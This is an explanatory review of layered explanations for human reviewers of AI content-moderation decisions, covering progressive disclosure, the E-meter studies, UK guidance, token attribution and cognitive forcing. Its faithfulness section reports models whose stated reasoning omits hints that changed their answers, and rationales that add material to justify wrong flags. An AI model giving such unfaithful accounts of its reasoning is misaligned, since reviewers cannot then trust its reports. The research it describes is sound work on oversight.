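# Layered explanations of AI decisions for human reviewers

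## What is a layered explanation, and why not show everything at once?

A layered explanation presents an AI system's decision in levels. The reader first sees a short conclusion, and can then open the reasons for it, the material it is based on and perhaps an account of how the system works. These explanations have several audiences, including the people a decision affects. The *reviewer*, who must confirm, change or overturn the decision, has the most work to do. On a social media platform, the reviewer is a moderator.

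Suppose a moderator has perhaps twenty seconds for each post, and an AI system has flagged a reply that reads, in full, "They're crawling out of the walls again." The screen shows the system's conclusion, or *verdict*, that the reply "violates the hate speech rule". It might also show a *rationale*, the reason given in words for the verdict, which here is that the post likens migrants to insects. And there might be *evidence*, meaning material the moderator can check without trusting the AI's reasoning, such as the text of the rule and the conversation around the reply.

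In this case, whether the AI is right depends on the conversation above the post. It is probably right if people were arguing about a hostel for asylum seekers, but wrong if they were swapping advice about cockroaches in a rented flat. Nobody could discover that error by reading the rationale, which is fluent and fits the words of the post.

A moderator who removes the cockroach complaint because the AI flagged it shows *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right, as when the moderator allows the remark about the hostel. Platforms hope for *complementary performance*, in which human and AI together decide more accurately than either would alone. To see how demanding this is, suppose the AI alone judges 90 of 100 posts correctly, and the moderator alone 85. Each AI error the moderator catches adds one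 to the 90, and each correct verdict the moderator overturns subtracts one. If the moderator catches four errors and overturns three correct verdicts, the total is 91, just above what the AI achieves alone. If the moderator catches four but overturns five, the total is 89, and the AI alone would have been more accurate.

If one screen showed the verdict, the rationale, the rule, the forty replies, the words that drove the classification, and the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right, the moderator could read only a fraction of it in twenty seconds and might not read the useful part. Layering assumes that a designer can pick what should come first and that the moderator will know when to read further. Either assumption can be wrong. Whether layering helps is also a separate question from whether a given piece of information helps at all. Researchers have studied which information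 to show, and in what form, far more often than they have compared staged display with showing everything at once.

### From training wheels to explanations

Layered explanations use an interface technique called *progressive disclosure*, which shows the essentials first and the detail on request. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) trace it to the Xerox Star, an office computer of the early 1980s, and to the first word processors. They cite John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers's 1984 article "Training Wheels in a User Interface" for the original idea. Designers hid the advanced controls from beginners, who made fewer mistakes at the start and learned the system more effectively.

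Layering an explanation can hide information that a reviewer needs to make the right decision. For example, a moderator who never opens the thread may mistakenly delete a complaint about cockroaches. Hiding an advanced software menu is less risky, because a beginner who never finds it loses little that day and may be safer without it.

Designers have still applied the idea to automated services. The design studio IF includes it in a catalogue of patterns for such services. In its example, a user sees "task completed yesterday" and can open a second screen with the exact date, the name of the automated service that did the task and an option to get digital proof. IF intends the pattern for users who want to understand a decision or seek redress. The only drawback it lists is that several teams have to agree on what the levels are.

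Springer and Whittaker came to progressive disclosure through research on users, and the studies they reviewed had conflicting results. In some, people had a higher opinion of a system once they could see how it worked. In others, explanations led people to question a system even when it was correct, or took more effort than users thought they were worth. Springer and Whittaker summarise René Kizilcec's 2016 work as suggesting that some explanation could raise trust but further explanation could harm it.

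### The E-meter studies

To study this, Springer and Whittaker built the E-meter, a web page with a text box and a gauge. As a person wrote about something that had happened to them, the gauge filled and turned greener if the writing seemed positive, or emptied and turned redder if it seemed negative.

The model underneath was a plain linear regression. It gave each word it recognised a fixed positive or negative weight, and the rating was in effect a running total of those weights. Springer and Whittaker trained it on 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods, and kept the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. The model was not very accurate. It explained about a quarter of the variation in mood (R² = 0.25) and was off by nearly 16 points on average on the gauge's 0-to-100 scale. This mattered little for the experiment, because the researchers wanted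 to watch people deal with a system that makes mistakes. They also chose emotion because people know how they feel and can compare the machine's answer with their own.

The E-meter came in two versions that ran on the same model. The document-level version showed only the gauge. The word-level version also coloured each word as the person typed it, green for positive and orange or red for negative, so the writer could see which words were moving the gauge.

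For Study 1, Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions, leaving 74. Participants first watched animations of the two versions processing filler Latin, so that they couldn't judge by particular words, and predicted how accurate each version would be for them. They expected the word-level version to be slightly more accurate, giving it a mean rating of 4.57 against 4.24 for the other. One participant explained that knowing exactly how the system reached its answers made it seem more reliable. Everyone then used both versions, half of them in each order.

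Participants then used each version to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week, and the early advantage disappeared. When Springer and Whittaker asked which version they would prefer in future, 37 chose the word-level version and 37 chose the document-level one. Trust in the two versions did not differ either.

The detail may have lost its appeal because it was distracting. Thirteen participants said the colours distracted them, and one would have minded less with a way to turn them on and off. Yet a standard workload questionnaire, which people filled in after each round of writing, showed no difference between the versions (t(73) = −0.05, p = 0.95). Springer and Whittaker suspect that a more sensitive measure, taken during the task, might have detected one. Some people may also have called the colours distracting when they were bothered by the mistakes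 the colours revealed. The complaint may not apply to moderators, because participants saw the colours while writing their own text, whereas a moderator reads a post that somebody else has finished.

The other reason is more relevant to reviewers. Both versions added up the same word weights, but 24 per cent of those who preferred the bare gauge, or about nine people, said they liked it because it took all of their writing into account. Without the coloured words, they credited it with an understanding of context that it lacked. People who saw the colours could judge the E-meter more harshly. One participant had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, saw that the E-meter had marked the word as unimportant, and could not overlook this.

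Study 2 was exploratory. Twelve students wrote the same kind of account while thinking aloud, and then gave interviews. Six saw the word colours as they typed. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished, and then pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" to see the colours. The researchers lacked audio for two sessions, one from each group, and analysed the remaining ten.

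Several students thought that the E-meter coloured too many words and wanted it to colour only the few that mattered, which one of them called the "big emotionally heavy words". Several also doubted the system because it gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which they thought should be neutral. The negative weight was reasonable, though, since psychologists have found that frequent use of the first person singular is associated with depression and low mood.

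Others could not reconcile the colours with the gauge. They assumed that the rating was a ratio of positive to negative words, so they expected a mostly green paragraph to get a positive rating. The model instead added up a weight for each word. If four mildly positive words count +1 each and "upset" counts −6 (the figures are made up), the total is −2, and the gauge leans towards red even though the paragraph is mostly green. One participant eventually worked this out, and remarked that "upset" seemed to polarise the meter. Springer and Whittaker concluded that people begin with a rough theory of how a system works and examine it only when something doesn't fit.

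### One button, several presses

The design proposal grew out of a chance moment in Study 2. A participant who had already opened the word colours pointed at the button again and asked whether there was more behind it. There was not. What this person wanted was "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". Springer and Whittaker sketched an E-meter that would oblige:

1. At the start the user sees only the gauge.
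2. A first press of the button brings up one sentence, which explains that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the user's words.
3. A second press shows a small set of words, those that contributed most and in which the model has high confidence.
4. Another press reveals further words that contributed.
5. Later presses describe how the researchers collected the training data, or summarise the model.

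They also outlined a medical version. A clinical tool would first show a patient's predicted risk with a short written explanation. On request, it would chart the factors that contributed most, then show similar patients and their outcomes. Only a user who kept asking would reach an interactive tool for editing the patient's details and seeing how the prediction changes.

The justification for layered explanations comes partly from the social sciences. People explain things to one another in turns, and they do so when the situation calls for it. A button lets users decide when they need an explanation, without showing explanations to users who did not ask for them.

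Springer and Whittaker left testing this design for future work. The closest they came was Study 2, in which six people waited for a single layer behind a single button and six others saw the colours throughout, and they reported no comparison between the two groups. What people said about too much and too little detail gives reasons to try progressive disclosure, but the studies did not measure whether it works.

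The E-meter's layers also don't transfer directly to a moderation queue. Nearly everything behind its button explains how the model works. That was enough for users judging a reading of their own feelings, because they already knew the right answer. A moderator has to work out the right answer from the rule and the thread, so designers need to reconsider what goes into each layer.

### Feedback that hides errors

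One argument for starting simple is a poor fit for reviewers. Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, partly because it hides the system's potential errors and lets them form a workable idea of how it operates. They hope that progressive disclosure will make intelligent systems more accepted. That is a reasonable aim for the maker of a mood-tracking app, but a reviewer's job is to find the errors. Judged as a reviewer, the participant who could not get past "isolated" was doing well, while the nine or so who thought the gauge understood context were on their way to relying on it too much.

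But the students' trouble with "I" shows that detail can also turn people against a correct answer. For a reviewer, that is under-reliance, which also reduces accuracy. If a simpler first layer removed many false alarms and hid few real errors, reviewers would benefit from it too. The E-meter studies can't show whether a simpler first layer usually does this, because Springer and Whittaker reported what people preferred, how much they trusted the system and how accurate they thought it was, but not how often they correctly caught a wrong rating.

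The postponed detail is still only one press away, but it helps only if the reviewer opens it. Drawing on the psychology of persuasion and of fast and slow thinking, Springer and Whittaker hold that people rely on quick rules of thumb until something violates their expectations. The errors a moderator is most likely to miss are those that look as expected. For example, "Violates the hate speech rule" looks plausible above a line about things crawling out of the walls, so nothing prompts the moderator to check the thread. If their account is right, showing detail on request works best for errors the reviewer already half suspects. To catch plausible errors, the reviewer needs either a clue in the first layer or some other reason to look.

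### What the UK guidance recommends

The UK has official advice on layering in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in May 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the country's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The government had asked for the guidance in a 2018 industrial agreement on AI. It is meant to help organisations explain decisions to the individuals affected, such as patients or loan applicants.

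Leslie and Briggs (2021) summarise the guidance's six types of explanation in a workbook of the same title. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language. A responsibility explanation covers who developed and runs the system, and who to contact for a human review. The other four deal with the data behind the decision, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact on people.

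Layering is a way to avoid giving all six explanations at once. In *Task 6*, its chapter on presentation, the ICO advises organisations to put the explanations they have prioritised in a first layer and the others in a second and possibly a third, to avoid "information (or explanation) fatigue". On a website, the layers could be expanding sections, tabs or links. The priorities depend on the setting, the stakes, the urgency, the kind of data involved and what the audience already understands. The ICO adds that the first layer should start a conversation, and that people should be able to discuss the decision with a competent human.

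The ICO is less definite about what belongs in the first layer. According to its *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, rationale and responsibility are usually among the priorities, which can go in the first layer. According to its *Task 1*, organisations should document those two early but may not wish to put them in the first layer. The ICO's layers also differ from the ones Springer and Whittaker proposed. Each press of their button gives more detail about how the system arrived at a rating, while the ICO's second layer answers other questions, such as whether the system treats people fairly. The ICO bases its case for layering on the rest of its guidance and its engagement with industry, and cites no experiment.

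The advice has never been binding. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. It is also under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, changed the rules on automated decisions. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026).

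A statutory code on AI and automated decision-making is on the way. The ICO published the draft guidance that will inform it, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). On the same day, it listed an AI code of practice among its plans for the coming year (ICO, 2026). The code had still not appeared by 2 November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it.

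The draft's rules apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it matters legally whether the reviewer is really deciding. Someone who approves every verdict without reading it may not count as meaningful human involvement.

The 2020 guidance calls reviewers "implementers", and its main advice for them is about training. In *Task 5*, the ICO says they should learn the basics of machine learning and the limits, benefits and risks of automated decision support. The layering advice is about the people affected by decisions, whose priorities are a poor guide to a reviewer's. For example, someone refused a loan by a bank may first want to know whom to contact, whereas the moderator needs to see the thread.

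## What goes into each layer, and where does it come from?

In an invented example, a user of a platform posts "Lovely quiet morning at the café until the pensioners descended like seagulls." The platform's hate speech rule, rule 4, bans comparing people to animals because of a characteristic such as age, race or religion. An exception allows jokes about a group the author belongs to. An AI system flags the post, and the moderator can open an explanation with five layers.

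| Layer | Question it answers | What the moderator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | What did the AI conclude, and how firmly? | "Violates the hate speech rule", 0.62 |
| Rule and highlights | Which rule, and which words? | Rule 4, with "pensioners" and "seagulls" marked |
| Rationale | Why would those words break that rule? | "The post compares older people to scavenging birds." |
| Evidence and context | Does the reason hold for this post? | The whole of rule 4, and a thread in which the author says she is secretary of a walking club for over-seventies |
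| Facts about the model | How often is the AI wrong on posts like this? | Moderators cleared 45 of the last 100 posts it flagged under rule 4 |

The author is one of the pensioners, so the exception applies and the verdict is wrong. The moderator can discover this only in the fourth layer.

### The verdict and its confidence

Platforms get verdicts from two kinds of model. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of posts that people have labelled, and isn't given the written rule. The other kind is given the rule each time it judges a post, so a platform can change the rule by editing the text, without retraining the model. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download. It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The model is still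 competitive a year later. Its smaller version scored 90.5 in the tests in *AdaGuard* (2026), slightly higher than the 90.3 scored by the paper's own new moderation model.

A classifier's verdict usually comes with a score between 0 and 1, but a model that writes its answer may give a word instead. In a sample output in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the confidence field reads "high", and the guide does not report how often verdicts with that label are right.

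A designer can get a confidence score by running the model many times on the same post and counting the answers. If 31 of 50 runs return "violates", the confidence is 31/50 = 0.62. This figure is rough. Its standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or about 0.07, so another 50 runs could easily give 0.55 or 0.69. The method also needs some randomness in how the model picks its words. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, turned the randomness off to get repeatable results when they tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. With it off, all 50 runs would normally give the same answer, so the confidence would be 0 or 1.

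Agreement between runs measures how consistent the model is, not how often it is right. If the model never receives the thread about the walking club, all 50 runs lack the fact that decides the case, and the moderator would learn nothing about the exception even if all 50 agreed.

### The rule

With a traditional classifier, the rule layer can show little more than the name of the label. A model that reads the policy can return the number or text of the clause it applied. This saves the moderator from searching a long policy. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's.

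They also asked models to justify their verdicts briefly and to copy out the parts of the policy that supported them. Two models tended to cite the same rules when they gave the same verdict and different rules when they disagreed. For example, Gemma 4 often labelled posts "rude" that Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. In those cases, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions.

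An accurate quotation can therefore still mislead. A model that flags the café post will probably quote the ban on animal comparisons, and a model that clears it will probably quote the exception. A moderator who sees only the quoted clause misses the part of the rule that could support the opposite verdict, so the evidence layer should show the whole rule.

### The highlighted words

Highlights usually come from *token attribution*, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score for its contribution to the verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to calculate the scores:

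- **Deletion** removes or masks a word and measures how much the model's output changes.
- **Gradient methods** measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real post.
- **Shapley values** come from game theory. The method considers adding the words in every possible order, and averages the change that each word makes when it arrives. SHAP is a popular set of tools for estimating these values.
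- **LIME** makes many altered copies of the post, sees how the model scores them, and fits a simple model that imitates it for posts like this one.

Suppose a simple classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word in a post and flags the post if the total is below zero. These weights are invented, and unlisted words count as zero.

| lovely | quiet | morning | café | pensioners | descended | seagulls | Total |
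|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The word "seagulls" outweighs the other six and decides the verdict. Colouring the words green and red could confuse the moderator here, as it did the E-meter's users, unless the screen also showed the numbers or made the colour of "seagulls" much stronger.

In a model like this, the methods agree. Deleting "seagulls" raises the total by 2.5, and the gradient for the word is −2.5. Its Shapley value is also −2.5, because adding the word changes the total by the same amount regardless of which words are already present.

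But this classifier would also count "seagulls" heavily against a post about actual seagulls. A better one would apply the −2.5 only when "pensioners" and "seagulls" appear together. Deleting either word would then remove the whole penalty, so the deletion method gives each word −2.5 for the pairing, and the two scores add up to twice the real effect. The Shapley method gives each word −1.25, because each is added second, which triggers the penalty, in half of the possible orders. Both answers are valid, since deletion shows what would happen without the word, while Shapley values divide the total among the words. The moderator sees only the colours and can't tell which of the two they represent.

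### The rationale

A model can write out its reasons before or after it reaches a verdict. Text it produces on the way to an answer is called a *chain of thought*, which gpt-oss-safeguard puts in a separate channel from its final output. OpenAI advises developers to have the model decide and then briefly justify the decision in one or two sentences or a few bullet points, preferably with rule numbers. The rationale in OpenAI's sample output reads: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

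This gives a designer two possible layers, a short justification and the longer chain of thought behind it. The longer text is not necessarily more reliable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model has to apply. A moderator who opens that layer could find reasoning about a rule the platform doesn't have.

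A rationale's fluency doesn't show whether it is right. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects hate speech in English, French and Greek and explains each detection. Eighteen people from organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety rated the explanations from 1 to 5. With the Claude model, the English explanations averaged 4.24 for content and 4.66 for fluency. In Greek, where the system wrongly flagged more posts, content fell to 3.35, but fluency was still 4.12. When the system misclassified a post, its explanation tended to add material to justify the label, some of it irrelevant. Evaluators also said explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was.

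### The evidence and the model's record

A platform can build the evidence layer without AI by fetching the thread, the full rule and perhaps the author's earlier posts from its own records. Deciding what to fetch is the hard part. If the model never received the thread, its explanation can't show that the thread matters, so a designer may want to include the thread for every reply.

Reference works can also serve as evidence. Liartis and colleagues built vocabularies of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, the online dictionary that anyone can edit. They contain 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry gives the term's offensive and harmless meanings, the group it targets and a link to the source. One Greek word means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur against gay men. A moderator can check the entry against the post without relying on the model's interpretation.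 However, Claude wrote the descriptions, so the entries are not wholly independent of AI. Legal experts reviewed all of the Greek descriptions but only a tenth of the English and French ones.

The last layer covers the model itself, and the most useful fact in it is *precision*, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules. Precision can be low even when overall accuracy is high. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a classifier that judged 94 per cent of 4,000 news-site comments correctly. But most of the comments were harmless, and of the 314 it flagged as toxic, 118 were not. A moderator reviewing those flags would have to overturn more than a third of them.

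Precision also depends on which posts the model examines. Majumdar and colleagues reported precision for four models, which scored 0.87 or 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled but between 0.31 and 0.55 on random posts. The researchers judged 84 per cent of the labelled posts harmful but under 3 per cent of the random ones, so a far larger share of the random posts could cause a false alarm. A figure from a published benchmark may therefore be badly wrong for a particular queue. The platform should calculate its own from its moderators' decisions on recent flags, as in the café example.

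### When the layers disagree

Different processes produce the layers, so the layers don't always match. The confidence of 0.62 comes from 50 runs, but the rationale comes from one of them, presumably one of the 31 that returned "violates". The other 19 runs may have produced a good argument for leaving the post up, which the moderator never sees. A designer could show one rationale from each side. If a fast classifier flags posts and a language model then explains them, the highlights may come from a different model from the one that writes the rationale. The rationale could then be about "seagulls" when the classifier had flagged the post because of "pensioners".

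A single model's rationale can also contradict its verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied models that screen chatbot conversations and write a rationale before each verdict. Sometimes the rationale identified a harm but the verdict was "safe", or the rationale found nothing wrong but the verdict was "unsafe". They trained a model on examples in which the rationale applied the policy correctly and the verdict followed from it. They also trained the internal parts associated with rationales and verdicts to work together. Both kinds of contradiction became less common.

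A visible contradiction between the rationale and the verdict gives a reviewer a reason to look more closely. Training can remove the contradiction without making the rationale the real basis of the verdict. Wang and colleagues report that a standard method of training on preferred answers scored slightly higher for consistency than their own method, 9.65 against 9.36 on user prompts, but did less to connect the internal parts.

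Asking for more detail can create inconsistencies too. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge whether texts were toxic and give reasons, then asked each model whether its reasons were sufficient or needed additions. Llama-8B rated its reasons sufficient for about 40 to 60 per cent of texts, yet supplied more at least 80 per cent of the time. A "more reasons" button that used a model like this would usually produce more reasons, whether or not there was anything to add. The larger Llama-70B kept to its original reasons for over 90 per cent of texts. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent.

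### Detail that extends the first layer

One way to keep layers consistent is to build the detailed explanation from the simple one. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) does this for an AI that predicts house prices. The basic explanation is a short list of factors that apply to typical houses. For unusual houses, the detailed explanation keeps the same list and shows what to add to each factor.

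In their example, a typical house has under 2,500 square feet of living area, and each 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the predicted price. For larger houses the explanation adds an increment of $120,000, which makes $215,000. In general:

predicted price = sum of (base factor + increment) × value

The increment is zero for typical houses. Training also penalises increments, which pushes them towards zero for large houses unless they make the explanation noticeably more accurate. People therefore have fewer new numbers to learn.

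Bo and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. A "global" explanation used one list of factors for all houses. A "subglobal" one used two unrelated lists, one for each type of house. A "local" one used LIME to produce a new list for every house. In a first study, 14 students tried several versions while thinking aloud. Some liked that the incremental version gave them fewer numbers to remember, but one found the extra addition time-consuming.

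The main study had 160 online participants, who each saw one type of explanation. They estimated the AI's prediction for 30 houses, first without the explanation and then with it. Without the explanation, people who had trained on the global version were off by about $270,000 on average, compared with about $173,000 for the other three groups. The average house cost about $590,000. The incremental and global groups took about 47 seconds per estimate, and the other two took about 56. The incremental explanation was as quick to use as the simplest one and gave as good an understanding as the two separate lists, but participants did not rate it as more helpful or the task as easier.

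These participants may have been unusually good with numbers, since another 336 people failed the screening questions. They also had to predict the AI's output, which is different from noticing its errors. The increments appeared automatically for every large house, so the study did not test whether people would open them.

A moderation system could copy this structure. The basic explanation might be that comparing people to animals counts heavily against a post, and the increment might be that it counts much less when the author belongs to the group being compared. But a moderator who saw only the basic explanation would get the café post wrong, so the screen should show the increment automatically, as Bo and colleagues' screen did.

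### Is the stated reason the real cause?

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the verdict. Sun distinguishes it from plausibility, whether an explanation seems sensible to people, and from utility, whether it helps them do their task. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a legal AI whose reasoning sounds right but hides a bias learned from its training data.

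A faithful rationale can still support a wrong verdict. The AI may really have flagged the café post because the post compares older people to birds, but the moderator should still overturn the flag. For a single post, checking the rule and the thread matters more than knowing how the model reached its verdict. Faithfulness matters when the moderator trusts a verdict because its reasons sound good, or when engineers use the reasons to work out why the same mistake keeps happening.

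The gap between an explanation and the AI's prediction is easiest to measure when the explanation is itself a calculation. Bo and colleagues compared the house price each explanation implied with the price the AI predicted. The average gap was about $54,000 for the incremental explanation, $68,000 for the global one and $32,000 for the local one. They could also remove the gap by letting the simple model make the predictions. This raised the average error for house prices only slightly, from $132,500 to $139,800, but reduced accuracy in predicting heart disease from 85 to 71 per cent.

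Written reasons need other tests, and a common one is to plant a hint in the input. Suppose an engineer adds the line "three moderators have already removed this post" to the model's input about the café. If the verdict changes from "allowed" to "violates" and the rationale mentions only seagulls, the rationale has left out the cause. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes cases like this, in which a model's answer switches to match a misleading hint while its chain of thought hardly changes. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned a hint they had relied on less than 20 per cent of the time.

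How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If a model's explanation mentions one influence, a moderator can't assume that it would have mentioned others.

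Researchers also cut the chain of thought short, remove steps or insert errors to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after the answer is fixed.

This is a reason for caution in moderation, where many posts are easy to classify. *AdaGuard* trained a model to choose when to reason, and one version reasoned only about a third of the time yet matched the score of a model that always reasoned. In the remaining cases, a chain of thought would have added little to accuracy and may have had little influence on the verdict.

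A platform could run a third test on individual posts by changing the factor that the rationale presents as decisive. *Position* (2026) describes this approach for chains of thought. In the café post, the platform could replace "like seagulls" with "at eleven o'clock". If the model still returns "violates", the comparison with birds did not decide the verdict, and the screen could show the moderator a warning. The test needs only one more run of the model, though it can miss cases in which several factors would each have been enough.

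All of these tests treat the model as a closed box. In contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified internal concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in words and when it answered directly, then suppressed them to see whether the answer became less likely. A close match between the concepts did not reliably show that they were driving the answer, so a rationale that mentions all the right things may still not be what caused the answer.

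Highlights have the same problem, even though they are calculated from the model. Dhara and Sheth applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to their toxicity classifier. SHAP concentrated on a few explicit words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread the credit over much more of the text. For one harmless comment, Integrated Gradients' highest-scoring tokens included "to" and "http", which would mean little to a moderator. SHAP's highlights were easier to read, but when the classifier wrongly flagged a comment, they sometimes rested on a single swear word or political term.

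Dhara and Sheth compared selected examples and did not measure how often the two methods disagree. Still, the examples show that the words marked for a moderator could depend on which method an engineer chose, even when the post, model and verdict are the same. Deleting the marked words and rerunning the classifier would at least show whether the verdict depended on them.

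## Should the reviewer see the AI's verdict first?

The E-meter proposal and the café example both put the verdict first, which has practical advantages. A moderator who reads "violates the hate speech rule" knows which part of a long policy to check and what sort of problem to look for. If the verdict matches their own impression, they can move to the next post within seconds. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues against leading with a recommendation, but accepts that doing so reduces what a person has to consider and may be the best approach for decisions at scale.

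The main objection to showing the verdict first is *anchoring*, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. A moderator who has just read the AI's verdict that "They're crawling out of the walls again" is hate speech will read the thread with that verdict in mind, and may miss the reply that mentions cockroaches.

Reading order alone can change how much an AI influences people. In an experiment in *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and a set of user reviews in either order, then reported their attitude to the product and their intention to buy it. The summary influenced their opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Opinions about a product have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether reading the summary first made people's judgments worse.

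*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the pull of AI advice on experts in pathology, who assessed cases on their own and with the AI. It used a measure called weight of advice, which in its basic form is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

If an expert's own estimate is 40, the AI suggests 60 and the expert settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. The average in the study was 0.51. Moving halfway towards a second opinion is often sensible, but the experts moved towards the AI's advice whether it would improve their assessment or make it worse. The advice also seemed to influence them more under time pressure, which moderators usually face.

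### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think the case through. Doctors do this with checklists and with pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice:

- In the "on demand" version, the advice stays hidden until the person clicks a button to see it.
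- In the "update" version, the person decides alone, then sees the advice and can change the decision.
- In the "wait" version, the advice appears only after 30 seconds.

For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The researchers programmed a simulated AI to be wrong on a quarter of the questions, where it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient. For comparison, some versions showed the advice and its explanation at once, and one had no AI.

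The table gives the share of answers that picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the AI's errors but hardly changed the total. To see why, let *p* be the share of cases that the AI gets right. Then:

accuracy = *p* × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − *p*) × accuracy when it is wrong

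Here *p* is 0.75. People who saw the advice at once scored 56 per cent in total and 8 per cent on the AI's errors, so they must have scored about 72 per cent when the AI was right. The same calculation gives about 67 per cent for the forcing designs. These figures are rough because the published ones are statistically adjusted averages. But they suggest that forcing made people reject more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its bad advice, and that the two effects nearly cancelled out.

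The forcing designs also left substantial over-reliance on the AI. On questions the AI got wrong, people using these designs did much worse than people with no AI.

The "on demand" version applies progressive disclosure to the verdict: the reviewer clicks a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer the button to a required first decision. A 30-second wait would exceed the moderator's entire allowance of 20 seconds.

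Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who trusted or liked a design more also tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong, so a platform that chose a display by asking moderators which they preferred could easily choose a bad one. The benefit also varied between people. On a stricter measure, which required both the right ingredient and its best replacement, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent on the AI's errors, while others went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

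### Arguments without a verdict

Miller thinks cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. He imagines two friends who help with decisions. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller says cognitive forcing is Bluster's approach with a pause added, because the explanation still covers only the option the AI prefers.

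He calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without choosing between them. If a doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

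For the café post, such a tool might set the comparison with seagulls against the possibility that the writer is a pensioner herself, which could prompt the moderator to look at the thread. But Miller intends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are rare enough for people to explore their options, and few moderation queues are like that. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

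In a study he cites, Jenny Rudolph observed trainee anaesthetists and found that those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An early verdict may therefore do little harm to a reviewer who really tries to disprove it.

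Experiments on evaluative AI have had conflicting results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), people estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. One group had no help. Each other group got either the AI's estimate, the evidence for and against a high income, both together, or two buttons, one revealing the evidence for and the other the evidence against. The version with buttons, which came closest to Miller's idea, did not significantly improve decisions, and people engaged with the evidence only superficially.

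Kornowicz reports that Le and colleagues had found the opposite earlier in 2024. Their participants classified house prices as low, medium or high, and made better decisions with evidence for several options than with a recommendation, without taking longer. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz hid all of it behind the buttons. But the buttons may not be the reason for the different results, because the tasks, payments and formats also differed.

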